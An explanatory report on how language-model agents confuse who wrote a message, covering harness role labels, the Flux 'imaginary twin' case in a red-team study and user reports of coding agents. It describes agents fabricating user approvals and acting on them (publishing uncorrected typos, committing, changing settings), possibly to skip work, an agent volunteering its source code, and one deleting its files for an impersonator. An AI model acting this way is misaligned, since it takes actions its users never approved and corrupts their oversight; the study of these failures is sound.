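# When language-model agents mistake their own messages for another agent's

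## How an agent's own message comes back to it

An AI agent that posts in a shared channel, such as one on Discord or Slack, often reads its own posts again later. Sometimes it mistakes one of them for a message from someone else, even from a second copy of itself, and acts on that belief. Whether it can avoid the mistake depends heavily on what the surrounding software shows it about who wrote each message.

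An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can read messages, use tools and act over many steps. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and contains the best-documented case of the error. In that study, twenty researchers probed and attacked six agents on two Discord servers for two weeks. The paper uses "believed" only to describe what an agent did and reported, and this report uses "mistake" and "take for" in the same way.

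An instance is one running copy of a model. Several instances can share a model, a name and even an account, but each has its own context, which is the text the model receives at each step. Sending a message doesn't change the model's parameters. When the message comes back, the model therefore has only the text in its context, including any log the software adds, and no separate memory of having sent it.

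The harness is the program around the model that assembles its context and carries out its actions. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects a model to Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and other messaging apps, is a useful example because its code and documentation are public. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when a user writes to OpenClaw, a component on the host machine gathers the chat history, the agent's skills and its permitted tools into a context, then calls the model. The model therefore receives Discord messages only in the form the harness gives them.

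Each piece of text in the context has a role, a label from the chat format: system for standing instructions, user for incoming messages, assistant for the model's own turns, and tool for the output of tools. The format suits one person talking to one model. Messages from a channel with five people and three agents have to fit into the same four roles, none of which means "something you said earlier, as it appeared in public". The harness has to rely on other authorship cues, meaning anything in the context that shows who wrote a message, such as a name, an account ID, a signature, or a record of sending.

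### Four routes back

A returned message is one that an agent sent and that later re-enters its context. The most common route is the conversation history. The agent writes a reply, the harness saves it in a transcript, and at the next step the reply comes back in the assistant role. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the files OpenClaw leaves on disk, shows the agent's user-facing text, intermediate reasoning and tool-related messages all recorded under the assistant role. The transcript therefore keeps the role label, which is the strongest sign that the agent wrote the message, but details of the channel may be lost because OpenClaw stores sender identifiers in separate session metadata, and only optionally.

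An assistant turn doesn't prove that anyone saw the text, though. OpenClaw can let an agent listen to messages in a room that aren't addressed to it. According to OpenClaw's *Ambient room events*, the model's final text stays private in that mode, and the agent has to call a message tool to post anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also answers chat messages through a tool. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* explains that the user's terminal shows the tool call and a confirmation such as "sent", while the reply itself appears on the other platform. For an agent that posts this way, the tool call is the record of sending. If the harness later trims that call from the context, the agent loses its best evidence that it wrote the public post.

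An agent's post can also come back as a channel event, as if it came from outside. The harness then usually puts it in the user role. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, earlier channel messages go under a heading that begins "Chat messages since your last reply", and the new one goes under "Current message". OpenClaw also labels each message in a group with its sender, and passes structured history to the model as untrusted text in the user role.

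This block normally leaves out the agent's own replies because it excludes anything already in the transcript. Telegram groups are an exception. OpenClaw keeps a rolling window of recent messages there, 50 by default. When the agent is only listening, OpenClaw gives the model the whole window so that it can see its own recent posts. The aim is sensible, since an agent that can't see what it just said may well say it again. But the agent's posts then appear in the user role alongside everyone else's, and only the sender label distinguishes them.

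The two records also drop old messages by different rules. For direct messages on Telegram, OpenClaw limits the channel window by number of messages and the transcript by number of user turns. A post can therefore drop out of the transcript, where the assistant role marked it as the agent's own, while its copy remains in the channel window.

Claude Code wraps a channel event in a tag and automatically adds one attribute, the name of the connector that delivered the event. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, the tag includes the sender's name or ID only if the connector's developer added it.

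An agent can also retrieve its own messages with a tool, offered by many harnesses, that fetches a channel's recent history. The posts then arrive as a tool result. The Discord tool in the *MCP Tool Catalog*, the documentation of a small open-source project, returns one message per line, newest first, with a timestamp, the author's name and the author's ID. Many channel events carry less information, but nothing in the line marks a message as the agent's own, and the tool role identifies the tool, not the writer. Identifying details are also easily lost before they reach the model. OpenClaw shows the model only the "content" field of a tool result and strips the "details" field, so the model never sees an author ID that a developer stores under "details".

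An agent that fetches message history may also find posts under its own name, made in another session, that its current context does not otherwise mention. This can happen with Implexa's *discord thread reader*, an add-on for OpenClaw, which reads threads directly from Discord, including those where the agent has no active session.

The last route is a summary or a memory file. When a context grows too long, the harness replaces its older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenClaw keeps the summary beside the recent turns. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied also had a long-term memory file and daily logs, and the harness prompted them to save whatever was important just before compaction. Turning separate turns into a block of prose removes their roles, so a reader can tell who said something only if the prose includes that information. If the text says "I offered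 to delete the old backups", a reader who knows whose file it is can identify who made the offer. That can't be recovered from "There was an offer to delete the old backups".

### One exchange, four renderings

Take an invented exchange. In a Discord channel Dana asks whether last night's backup finished. An agent with the name Birch replies that it finished at 02:10 and offers to delete the old copies. Dana writes "Go ahead". Birch's model now has to decide what to do, and the harness could have given it the same three messages with any of these sets of labels (the IDs are much shorter than real ones):

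| Rendering | On Dana's question | On Birch's offer | On "Go ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant role | user role, "Dana" | assistant role | user role, "Dana" |
| Display names | user role, "Dana" | user role, "Birch" | user role, "Dana" |
| Bare numeric IDs | user role, 4471 | user role, 9038 | user role, 4471 |
| Unlabelled text | user role, nothing else | user role, nothing else | user role, nothing else |

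If the offer appears in the assistant role, the model can infer that it made the offer, that Dana accepted and that the deletion is now its job. But it can't check that the role is correct, because a harness can put any text in the assistant role, including text the model never wrote. It also can't tell from the role whether the offer ever reached the channel.

Display names require the model to take the extra step of matching "Birch" on the post with "Birch" in its standing instructions. That works if the instructions give the name that Discord displays. Even then, the match only shows that the post came from an account with the agent's name, and several instances can post from one account. Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, works this way by default. In a shared channel, it keeps a separate session for each user, so Bob can talk to it without inheriting Alice's history. An instance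 that serves Bob and reads the channel's history would find replies to Alice that appear under its own name but were produced in a different context. It would be correct to think "another copy of me wrote this", but it couldn't tell those replies from its own by the display name alone.

A model can't tell from bare IDs alone which account is its own. It can see that one account wrote the question and the approval and that a different account wrote the offer. It can guess from the content that 9038 is an agent with access to the backups. But to conclude that 9038 is itself, it needs its own ID somewhere in the context. Without that, the evidence fits a colleague with the same tools and writing style just as well, and the user role makes the model more likely to choose that explanation. Flux, one of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study, was reading posts tagged with its own user ID when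 it concluded that a second Flux existed.

In unlabelled text only order and content are left. The model can't even count the speakers. Three lines in the user role look, on the face of it, like one person who asks a question, answers it, offers to delete some files and then says to go ahead. A careful reader might suspect a second speaker from the switch between asking and answering, but would have to guess which lines belong to whom. (Whether a model can make up for the missing labels by recognising its own style is a question for experiments.)

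Something close to the unlabelled case seems to occur in practice. *DM Messages Lack Sender Attribution in LLM Context (BodyForAgent)* (2026), a troubleshooting guide for OpenClaw, describes a direct-message chat in which Alice asks the agent whether it is free that evening and the agent agrees to come at eight. The model receives these messages without being told who wrote each one. WhatsApp marks messages from the account's own side with a flag, but according to the guide, the harness drops the flag before it builds the model's text. A program compiled the guide from community discussions, so its account of the code may be unreliable. However, the BodyForAgent field does appear in earlier OpenClaw documentation, which described it as the main text the model sees for the current message and advised plugin developers to limit it to what the sender had just written.

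### Three ways to get the author wrong

If Birch mistakes its own offer for another instance's, Dana's "Go ahead" seems to be addressed to that other instance. Birch may then leave the work to a twin that doesn't exist, or write to the twin to divide up the work. Mistaking one's own message for someone else's is a self-as-other error, and the imaginary twin is its best-known form.

Birch could instead take its offer for something Dana wrote. This is also a self-as-other error, but here Birch treats its own idea as an instruction from a person with authority. Shared accounts make this mistake easy. OpenClaw's *Groups* explains that the assistant uses its owner's messaging accounts and that WhatsApp has no separate bot user, so the agent's posts can go out under the owner's identity. With the iMessage connector for Claude Code, the owner starts by texting themselves, and the connector reads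 the Mac's message database and replies through the same Messages app. The person and the agent then presumably appear under one address, so the agent can't use an account ID to tell them apart, even if the harness passes it on accurately.

In the opposite error, called other-as-self, an agent takes someone else's message, memory or instructions for its own. Birch would make this error if a different agent posted that it had already deleted the old copies and Birch then reported the deletion as its own work. A harness can cause the error by placing foreign text in the assistant role or by loading one agent's notes into another's context. Fixing one error can make the other worse. For example, a rule that everything under the name Birch is Birch's own would stop an instance from attributing its own posts to another instance that doesn't exist, but would also make it claim posts that another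 instance did write.

### Why agents now meet their own posts so often

When most people used a model in a private window, the assistant role was nearly always enough to identify the model's own messages. Companies now put agents in team chat. Slack's *Infrastructure for AI Agents & Agentic Operations* describes agents with their own identities that people can tag like colleagues, and a triage agent that tags Devin, Cognition's coding agent, to fix a bug. Slack also offers an interface that lets any developer's agent start a channel for a task and post updates there as it works. GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, opens such a channel in 30% of its agent sessions. Giving each agent a separate identity prevents confusion with its owner's account, but doesn't show which instance of the agent wrote a given post.

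Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced messaging between Claude Code sessions. A session can list the user's other sessions and send one of them a message, sometimes without the user asking. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the harness labels the message for the receiving model as coming from another session, not from the user, and the message never counts as the user's consent. If two sessions have the same name, the sender also needs a short identifier. If a session addresses a message to its own name, the harness rejects it and notifies the model that the target is the current session.

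Claude Code also has an experimental team mode, in which several instances, each with its own context, leave messages in one another's mailbox files. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends it for work such as testing rival explanations of a bug in parallel. An instance in such a team routinely receives messages from other copies of the same model, so when it finds a message that reads like its own but that it has no record of sending, it can reasonably guess that another copy wrote it.

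## The Flux case: an agent that thought it had a twin

In February 2026, the agent Flux mistook some of its own Discord posts for those of another copy of itself. It published its source code so that it and the supposed copy could compare. According to the published account, no such copy existed. The confusion lasted about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues describe the incident in one paragraph of *Agents of Chaos*, in a case study on whether a stranger can trick agents into wasting computing resources.

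### A test meant to produce a loop

The case study began by accident, when some of the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and took Flux down, but it turned out that a user had been keeping the exchange going by stepping in every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to create a real loop. Flux must have been running again by then, though they don't describe how they brought it back.

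In the first two attempts, a non-owner (someone without administrative control over the agents) worked with only one agent, Ash. The non-owner first told Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The non-owner then told Ash to keep updating a file and also to monitor that file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. In the third attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on their recent projects.

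Shapira and colleagues list the same owner for Ash and Flux, Chris Wendler, one of the paper's authors, and the same model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group that deployed the agents, Flux began in a conversation with Ash instead of through the usual human setup. But each agent had its own virtual machine and files, so they were separate agents in practice.

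The researchers also gave the agents unrestricted shell access, put no limits on their tools and let them rewrite their own instruction files. Flux could publish something from its machine without approval.

### Six minutes on Discord

Both agents agreed to the request and started talking. Flux's earlier posts came back to it with its own user ID attached, and it treated them as messages from a second instance of itself. According to Shapira and colleagues, it concluded that it was "the same agent in two session contexts or forked from identical workspace state". An OpenClaw agent's workspace is the folder of text files that gives it its name, personality, instructions and memory. A fork here would mean that someone had copied the folder and started a second agent from the copy.

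Both ideas were plausible. OpenClaw runs one agent in several sessions. For example, a scheduled job can run in its own session and deliver its result to a channel. Copying a folder of text files is also easy. A real copy would presumably write much like Flux, so the style of the posts gave Flux no obvious reason for doubt.

Flux then began to post its source code publicly to compare it with the twin's. This made some sense as a test of the fork idea, since a fork should have the same code, but it couldn't reveal the actual mistake. If the "twin" was only Flux's own posts coming back, any code that came back would also match and seem to confirm the fork idea. Flux needed evidence that would distinguish a fork from its own posts, such as a record of which messages it had sent.

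Ash, which was following the exchange from outside, recognized the mistake: "they're reading their own messages and interpreting them as 'the other Flux' responding". Ash didn't intervene, and the researchers don't explain why. Its task was to compare notes, not to supervise Flux. The study's agents also rarely acted on their own initiative, and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to work autonomously.

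After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation. Shapira and colleagues write that it did so on its own, but they don't explain what changed its conclusion. The study's website marks Ash's diagnosis with the speech-bubble symbol it uses for links to Discord messages, which suggests that Ash wrote the diagnosis on Discord and not just in its private reasoning. If Flux was reading that channel, the diagnosis may have helped it, whether or not Ash intended it to.

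### What Flux gave away

The case study describes the posted material only as Flux's "own source code", which could mean several things for an OpenClaw agent. It could be parts of the OpenClaw program, which is open source, so posting them would reveal nothing. It could also be scripts Flux had written, since Bau Lab describes Flux as an agent that makes generative art and manages daily briefings.

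The workspace files would be the more sensitive possibility. They include a profile of the user, notes on the agent's environment and tools, and a long-term memory file. Flux's remark about "identical workspace state" suggests that it compared these files, but that is a guess. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux leaked a password or anyone's personal data in the episode, and they probably would have mentioned such a leak, since their paper is largely about them. Bau Lab also links to Flux's workspace files from its public page, so it evidently saw no harm in strangers reading at least the version posted there.

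"Publicly" also needs some qualification. The study ran on private Discord servers, so the audience was limited to the researchers, their guests and the other agents. But some of these people were actively trying to break the agents, and an agent's instructions and tool notes are useful to an attacker.

Other agents in the study showed some caution about such files when a person asked for them. Shapira and colleagues report that when a researcher demanded to see the long-term memory file of Ash, an agent running on the same model as Flux, Ash refused to show the whole file and offered only a record of what it had just removed. According to the published account, however, nobody asked Flux for its code. Flux volunteered it to settle a question about itself, so it had no suspicious request to refuse.

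### Does the user ID explain the error?

Shapira and colleagues write that Flux attributed its own posts to a second instance because the posts were tagged with its user ID. This is puzzling, because the tag was correct. A Discord user ID stays with an account even when the display name changes, and this one belonged to the account that had written the posts. If Flux made the mistake because of a correct tag, the problem must lie in how it interpreted the tag or in what else its context contained.

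Perhaps Flux didn't know that the ID was its own. The workspace files contain an agent's name and a description of its character, but neither Shapira and colleagues nor Bau Lab describes a file for recording the agent's account ID. Flux could have written the ID in its long-term memory file, but according to the OpenClaw documentation that Shapira and colleagues cite, the harness loaded that file automatically only in private sessions. Flux might therefore not have seen the note in a shared channel.

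A missing ID would explain why Flux failed to recognise its own messages, but not why it thought a twin had written them. An unknown number on a message suggests that a stranger wrote it. Flux must have inferred that the writer was also Flux from the display name, the content of the posts or the ID itself.

So Flux may have recognised the ID and still gone wrong. Unlike a turn in the assistant role, a message with a sender's tag looks like it came from outside. If the tag names Flux, the message seems to come from both someone else and Flux, and a second Flux would explain both. This fits the case study's "because" better than a missing ID does. Telling Flux its ID then wouldn't be enough, and it would also need to know that its own posts could come back looking like incoming messages. But this too is a conjecture, since the case study doesn't record which role the posts had, or whether they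 arrived as channel events or through a tool that reads history.

Flux may have been partly right. If one session of Flux wrote the posts and a different session read them, the second session was correct that another instance had written them, and wrong only if it imagined a separate agent with its own workspace. Ash couldn't have ruled this out from the channel, since both sessions would have used Flux's account. A transcript of the session that inferred the twin could show whether that session had also written the posts. For this case study, the website links to a Discord log and one of Ash's sessions, but not to any of Flux's.

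Another case study in the paper gives some evidence of how Kimi K2.5 handles Discord IDs. A researcher who had been asking Ash for sensitive information changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the user ID hadn't changed and refused. When the same person opened a new private channel, where Ash had no earlier messages to compare with, Ash accepted the name and went on to delete its own memory and configuration files. So the model could use an ID well when the context contained something to match it against. This fits the idea that Flux hadn't been told its own ID, though matching two messages from the same stranger is easier than recognising oneself.

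The tag alone can't have caused the error. Every Discord account has a user ID, and six agents posted on Discord for two weeks, yet Shapira and colleagues describe only one imaginary twin. In the fourth attempt, they had Ash and Flux answer each other's posts at length, and they report no relapse. Flux's correction of its own mistake may have protected it, if that correction was still in its context. Flux may also have read the channel in a different form, since the relay ran on scheduled jobs.

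Ash's diagnosis also suggests that Flux's error didn't come from a general inability of Kimi K2.5 to think of the right explanation. Ash ran on the same model and was watching the same exchange, and it found that explanation while Flux was still looking for its twin. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the two agents had different files and histories. Ash also only had to notice one account talking to itself, whereas Flux had written the posts and had to work out its own relation to their author.

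A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take Flux's context from just before the error and run the model on it many times, changing one thing at a time. They could add a line with Flux's ID, remove the tags, move the posts into the assistant role or swap in another model. Shapira and colleagues did none of this, which is reasonable for a study that was looking for loops, but their explanation of the error remains a hypothesis.

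They also call the failure "unique to multi-agent communication" and write that it has no single-agent analogue. That seems too strong. Ash got Flux talking, but the posts that misled Flux were Flux's own, and an agent alone in a channel with one person could come across its own posts in the same way. The presence of other agents may have made it easier for Flux to believe in a twin, but the case doesn't show that the mistake required them.

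### One hour or nine days

The fourth attempt is easy to confuse with the Flux episode. The non-owner told Ash and Flux to act as relays: whenever one posted, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents eventually designed a protocol for coordinating. The two published accounts differ on how long the exchange lasted and who ended it. In the February 2026 preprint, it lasts at least nine days, uses about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and stops when the owner intervenes. On the study's website, Shapira and colleagues write that it lasted about one hour on February 8 and that the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs.

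The website is probably the better source. Shapira and colleagues explain there that Wendler gave Claude Code the paper's text and the session logs of five agents, then directed it as it built the site and checked the text against the logs. Bau Lab's *Suggestions* page is for corrections found by this kind of proofreading, including claims that the logs contradict. The figure most likely changed because of such a correction. The claim that two agents were stuck in a loop for nine days probably uses the older figure.

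Both versions describe the Flux episode in the same words, as lasting about six minutes. This is mildly reassuring, because the checking that seems to have cut the reported length of the relay loop by more than a week did not change the Flux account. It would be more reassuring if Flux's logs were known to be among the five. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), which charts the files that agents wrote during the study, covers Ash, Doug and Mira but not Flux.

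The change also makes the fourth attempt weaker evidence that Flux seldom made the mistake. Nine days of conversation without another imaginary twin would have been decent evidence, but one hour is much weaker, especially since it fell on the day the website gives for the start of the looping tests.

### How far one case goes

Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often failures occur. They borrow their method from security testing, where a single concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. The Flux case is such a counterexample. An agent in real use on Discord mistook its own posts for another instance's and published code as a result, without an attacker steering it towards that mistake. The evidence is also better than an agent's later recollection would be, because there is a Discord log and Ash described the error while it was happening.

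The Flux case is almost no evidence of how often agents make this error. Nobody counted how many times the agents read their own posts, so we can't calculate a rate from the one error. The case studies were also chosen because something notable happened in them, which could make the error look more common than it is. But milder cases could just as easily have gone unnoticed, because an agent that credits its own suggestion to a colleague and carries on working does nothing as conspicuous as posting its source code.

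The study also can't show whether some models are more prone to the error. The four agents on Kimi K2.5 shared one server, and the two on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, were on another with a different owner. Doug and Mira also posted in a joint channel and read each other's summaries there, and Shapira and colleagues don't report either of them mistaking its own messages for another agent's. But the two groups differed in server, owner and work as well as model, and two agents are too few to support much of a conclusion.

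The software may have mattered as much as the model. Shapira and colleagues call their setup "homebrewed" because, according to OpenClaw's security guidance, its agents weren't meant for several users and untrusted people shouldn't be able to message them directly. They also found that the agents' memory carried over rather unreliably between sessions, though they expected this to improve quickly. An agent with a reliable record of its own posts might never have looked for a twin.

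## Other reports from deployed agents

Flux mistook its own posts for another agent's. Users of coding agents have reported a similar error, in which the agent writes a line that sounds like the user and then obeys it. In other reports, an agent mistakes a colleague's name or messages for its own, or fails to recognise its own name. Most of these accounts come from one person each, and several of the proposed causes don't fit the evidence very well.

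### The agent's words taken for the user's

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from late January. Dwyer, an experienced programmer, had been running Claude Code for months with its permission prompts switched off, and had shown it how to deploy a few small websites. In the first case, Dwyer asked it to preview a draft article and list the five worst typos or errors. Claude Code found five real ones, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it answered "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and republished the article, so little harm was done.

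In the second case, the agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to run the search again for the missing routes, and answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" In the same answer, it praised a fare of $875 between Amsterdam and Johannesburg and said that the user would check the other routes by hand, although Dwyer had said none of this.

Dwyer's April follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It adds a case from Reddit in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and then claimed that the user had given the order. An H100 is an expensive Nvidia chip for AI work that people often rent, and tearing down a rented machine can destroy the data stored on it. In another case, from a user called nathell, the agent asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own reply as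 approval. (To commit is to record changes in a project's history.) According to nathell, several background commands had finished after the question, and the agent mistook the notices about them for the user's turn.

The same month, Edward James Young reported a version of this error that occurred without a pending question. Young and another user had Claude Code checking on training runs in an unattended loop. At some point between checks, it would write a message that began with the label "Human", then act on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them. The two users saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

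Someone who replied to Young had caught a similar case in late March. Claude Code had offered to commit some work and update the project's file of standing instructions. After a notice arrived that a helper agent had finished an experiment, Claude Code answered its own offer with "Yes, please commit" and an instruction to change one of the project's default settings. The user interrupted to say they hadn't written the message. The agent agreed to disregard it, but still described it as a message that had appeared to come from the user.

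Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had a similar problem. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user describes a session from May 2026 in which the agent, running on Opus 4.7, offered several options. A message reading "I choose B" in Chinese then appeared, with a date, a time and the tags that Cursor puts around real queries. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent treated it as the user's reply. Other messages the user hadn't sent were instructions to continue an interrupted response, and the repeated requests used up part of the user's paid allowance. The user later received about $30 in compensation but stopped using Cursor.

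In *Cursor Responds to Ghost Messages Which Were Never Sent*, MikePendo reports having to undo changes Cursor's agent made on instructions nobody gave. In MikePendo's example, the agent responded to an empty message that was never sent.

Claude Code's public repository also has an issue about a model that "fabricates tool output (and even a user instruction)". yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) attributes this to the harness cancelling part of a batch of tool calls, which leaves some results empty. The model then sometimes writes the expected results itself. yurukusa sells a handbook about such failures and so has a reason to make them sound important. But the account resembles the cases where a notice arrived in place of an answer, because in each the model produced text that should have come from outside but didn't arrive.

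### Harness or model?

Dwyer blamed the harness in April, writing that it was "somehow labelling internal reasoning messages as coming from the user". That would explain why the agent so confidently attributed the messages to the user, since it would have been correctly reading a context that was mislabelled.

This explanation doesn't account for the content of the messages. A model's reasoning normally goes over the request and the latest results. It doesn't thank itself or announce that it will check some flights by hand later. A wrong label could explain why the model believed that the user had written these lines, but not why it wrote them in the user's voice. The model must have produced the user's side of the conversation. A commenter on Young's post pointed out that a language model can predict both the user's text and the assistant's, and that it normally writes only the assistant's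 because the chat format marks where each turn begins and ends.

If the model writes the user's line before it ends its own turn, the harness has no obvious reason to file the line under anything but the assistant role. The label would then be right, and the model would have gone wrong in spite of it. The late-March case looks like this. In the excerpt from the terminal, "Yes, please commit" has the same bullet in front of it as the agent's other output, while the text that the user typed has a different mark. So Claude Code apparently classed the line as the agent's. (This is only the display, and the model may have received something different.)

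Dwyer later added an update that leaves the question open. Readers had reported similar errors with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and a bug in Claude Code can't explain those. They also suggested that the error tends to occur when a conversation nears the model's context limit. That may be true of some cases, but MikePendo's example came after a single message.

Cursor is the only product whose maker has confirmed a cause, and it confirmed two. One is purely a harness fault. In the thread about the "I choose B" message, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a Cursor staff member explains that the editor sometimes added a message about an interrupted response even though the response was complete. *Cursor automatically injects "Your previous response was interrupted" after every response* describes this fault on its own. After the model finishes,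 the editor tells it in the user's name to continue, and this repeats until someone stops it. The model could not have avoided mistaking who wrote the message, since it arrives in the user role and the model has little reason to doubt it.

The other fault involves the model, which sometimes copied the tags for user queries into its own output. Because Cursor hadn't made such tags harmless, the result could look like a real message from the user. The staff member said that the two faults together caused the costly loop. Cursor later reported that the false interruptions had become much less common, but it was still tracking the invented user messages. MikePendo saw instructions that no user had sent with Cursor's Composer 2 as well as with three Anthropic models, and concluded that the problem wasn't specific to a model. This suggests that the harness is at fault, though several models could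 also share the weakness.

Claude Code's harness may have indirectly made the error easier, because the user role in its logs is poor evidence that a person wrote the message. sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) counted 17,305 entries with the user role in the logs of 88 Claude Code conversations and found that a person could plausibly have typed only 13.3% of them. Nearly all the rest were tool results, which carry their own marker, so the figure probably overstates the confusion. But 632 entries contained reminders that the harness had written.

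For a long time, harness developers had few alternatives to putting notices in the user role. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user, and recommends the system role for facts the harness reports partway through a conversation. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model to accept system messages at that point, on May 28, 2026, after all the cases from January to April. If a model had just asked a question and then received a notice about a background command in the user role, the role suggested that the user had replied, but the text contained no answer. Supplying the answer would be a natural mistake for a model that predicts text. This is a conjecture, but it fits the late-March case and nathell's explanation.

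Anthropic doesn't seem to have addressed Dwyer's reports directly. In April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products but doesn't list confusion about who said what among the symptoms. One of the changes could have contributed. From March 26 to April 10, a bug made Claude Code discard the agent's older reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. An agent that has lost its reasons for acting might well attribute its actions to an instruction from the user. But the bug can't have caused the January cases, or the ones Young saw with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after fixing the bug.

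Two of Anthropic's release notes describe problems closer to this one. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Code had been treating scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other programs as keyboard input, and that these could no longer approve a pending action. So the harness had been presenting text from other sources as the user's, though not the model's own text. In July, Anthropic changed the notices about background tasks to state explicitly that no human input has occurred, which it wrote was to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on".

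That phrase is the closest thing to an official statement. It implies that approvals nobody gave were appearing in transcripts and that agents could act on them. The word "fabricated" also suggests that the model wrote them, while the remedy suggests that the notices helped trigger them. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026) places the note in a longer series of changes that separate task assignment from user approval. But the note gives no information about how often the failure occurred or in which models.

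Most likely, then, the model writes the false message in Claude Code, and the harness affects how often this happens and whether anything stops the action that follows. A log showing the role of every message in one of Dwyer's sessions would test this, but Dwyer's posts contain only screenshots.

Some of these mistakes may also be self-serving. A commenter on Young's post worried that a model could invent a user who allows it to skip a test, and so cheat without disobeying anyone. Both invented replies in Dwyer's case excused the agent from work. One told it to leave the typos alone, and the other told it to stop searching. But the order to tear down the H100 gave the agent more to do, and there are too few cases to tell whether a motive is involved or the pattern is a coincidence.

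### A message to itself through the browser

ithiria894, in *Claude Hacked Its Own Chat Session. Here's What Happened Next*, describes an agent whose words really did leave its session and come back under the user's label. ithiria894 had connected Claude Code to a browser in which one of the open tabs showed the session that was running. The agent listed the tabs, took a screenshot, found the box where the user types, filled it in and pressed Enter. The message began "Hello. I'm another Claude instance writing this via Chrome DevTools". There was no other instance. Claude Code delivered the message with a notice that the user had sent something new, exactly as it would have done if ithiria894 had typed it.

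The agent wasn't fooled, although the set-up seemed ideal for a repeat of the Flux case and included a false claim about a second instance. Its first reply noted that the system had treated the agent's text as the user's input. According to ithiria894, the agent had also known when it typed the message that the session was its own, so "another Claude instance" was closer to role-play than to a mistake.

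The agent probably recognised its message because the tool calls it had just used to type the message were still in its context. Flux may have had no such record. The case also counts against explaining Dwyer's reports by the harness alone. Here the harness labelled the agent's words as the user's and the agent still identified them correctly, so a wrong label evidently isn't enough to cause the error when the model's context shows what it has sent.

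The agent then argued with itself for three rounds about whether it had any access to its own workings. ithiria894 thought that it argued harder against its own words when they came back in the user role, and suggested using this for reviewing code. But nobody gave it the same words in the assistant role for comparison, and one of the messages contained an explicit request to refute it, so a forceful reply isn't surprising. The post is also inconsistent about whose idea the experiment was. ithiria894 first describes asking the agent to find its own tab and type into the chat, but later says the agent came up with this after hearing only "have fun".

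### Another agent's words taken for one's own

*Two bots, one confused server*, by Molina Soler, describes a case of the other-as-self error. Molina Soler had an OpenClaw agent called m900 on a Discord server and added a second bot, Nimbus, which ran on a different harness, Spacebot. For the first 48 minutes, m900 replied to every message and Nimbus didn't reply at all. Once Nimbus started responding, Molina Soler asked both bots to introduce themselves. m900 did so correctly, but Nimbus introduced itself as "@m900, the Spacebot configured in this server", and it repeated that it was m900 after Molina Soler changed its configuration. When asked why it hadn't been responding, Nimbus wrote a guide to checking Nimbus's configuration, as if Nimbus were another bot.

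The post attributes the confusion to weak standing instructions. In this account, Nimbus had to infer its identity from its context, found m900's messages there and partly merged its identity with m900's. By contrast, m900 starts each session by reading files that state its name, platform and what it can access.

Nimbus's introduction suggests a narrower mistake. Nimbus correctly said it ran on Spacebot, which m900 did not. But it lacked a name, and m900 was the only bot that had spoken in the channel for most of an hour. Nimbus could have picked up m900's name without mistaking any particular message of m900's for its own. The post doesn't show how Spacebot labelled those messages or what Nimbus's instructions contained, so we can't tell whether that is what happened. m900 also wrote the post, signing off as "the one that knew who it was", so its comparison of the two bots isn't impartial.

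HoffDesk's *Bug Report* (2026) alleges a more serious fault in OpenClaw, that it wrote one agent's replies into another agent's history in the assistant role. In April, HoffDesk had three agents, Wadsworth, Socrates and Daedalus, in one Telegram group, each with its own bot account. According to the report, compaction collected the whole group's messages and put every agent's replies into each agent's session. The agents then answered messages meant for others, or assumed they had already replied. HoffDesk quarantined the affected session files and advised using group chats only for short messages until OpenClaw fixed the problem.

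The quoted log lines are weak evidence for this. HoffDesk presents one line from Socrates's session, "Waiting on Daedalus to chime in", as a misplaced reply by Wadsworth. But *Compaction Ghost Bug Analysis* (2026), a companion document from the same day, introduces the same line as Socrates responding to a message meant for Daedalus. The next line supports the companion's reading, because it describes Matt, the human in the group, as "asking Wadsworth (the butler) to brief us", which is an odd thing for Wadsworth to write. If Socrates wrote both lines, they belong in its history. The fault would then be that Socrates speaks when nobody has asked it to, which can happen without a compaction error.

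The companion document places Socrates's session in a folder called "main", but HoffDesk uses that name for Wadsworth, so one of the documents may have the wrong file. HoffDesk also counts 40 mentions of Socrates and Wadsworth in Daedalus's session, as one would expect in a group chat among the three. Results of other agents' tool calls would be much harder to explain that way, but HoffDesk says it found some without quoting any. Compaction should leave a summary, not a series of short replies word for word.

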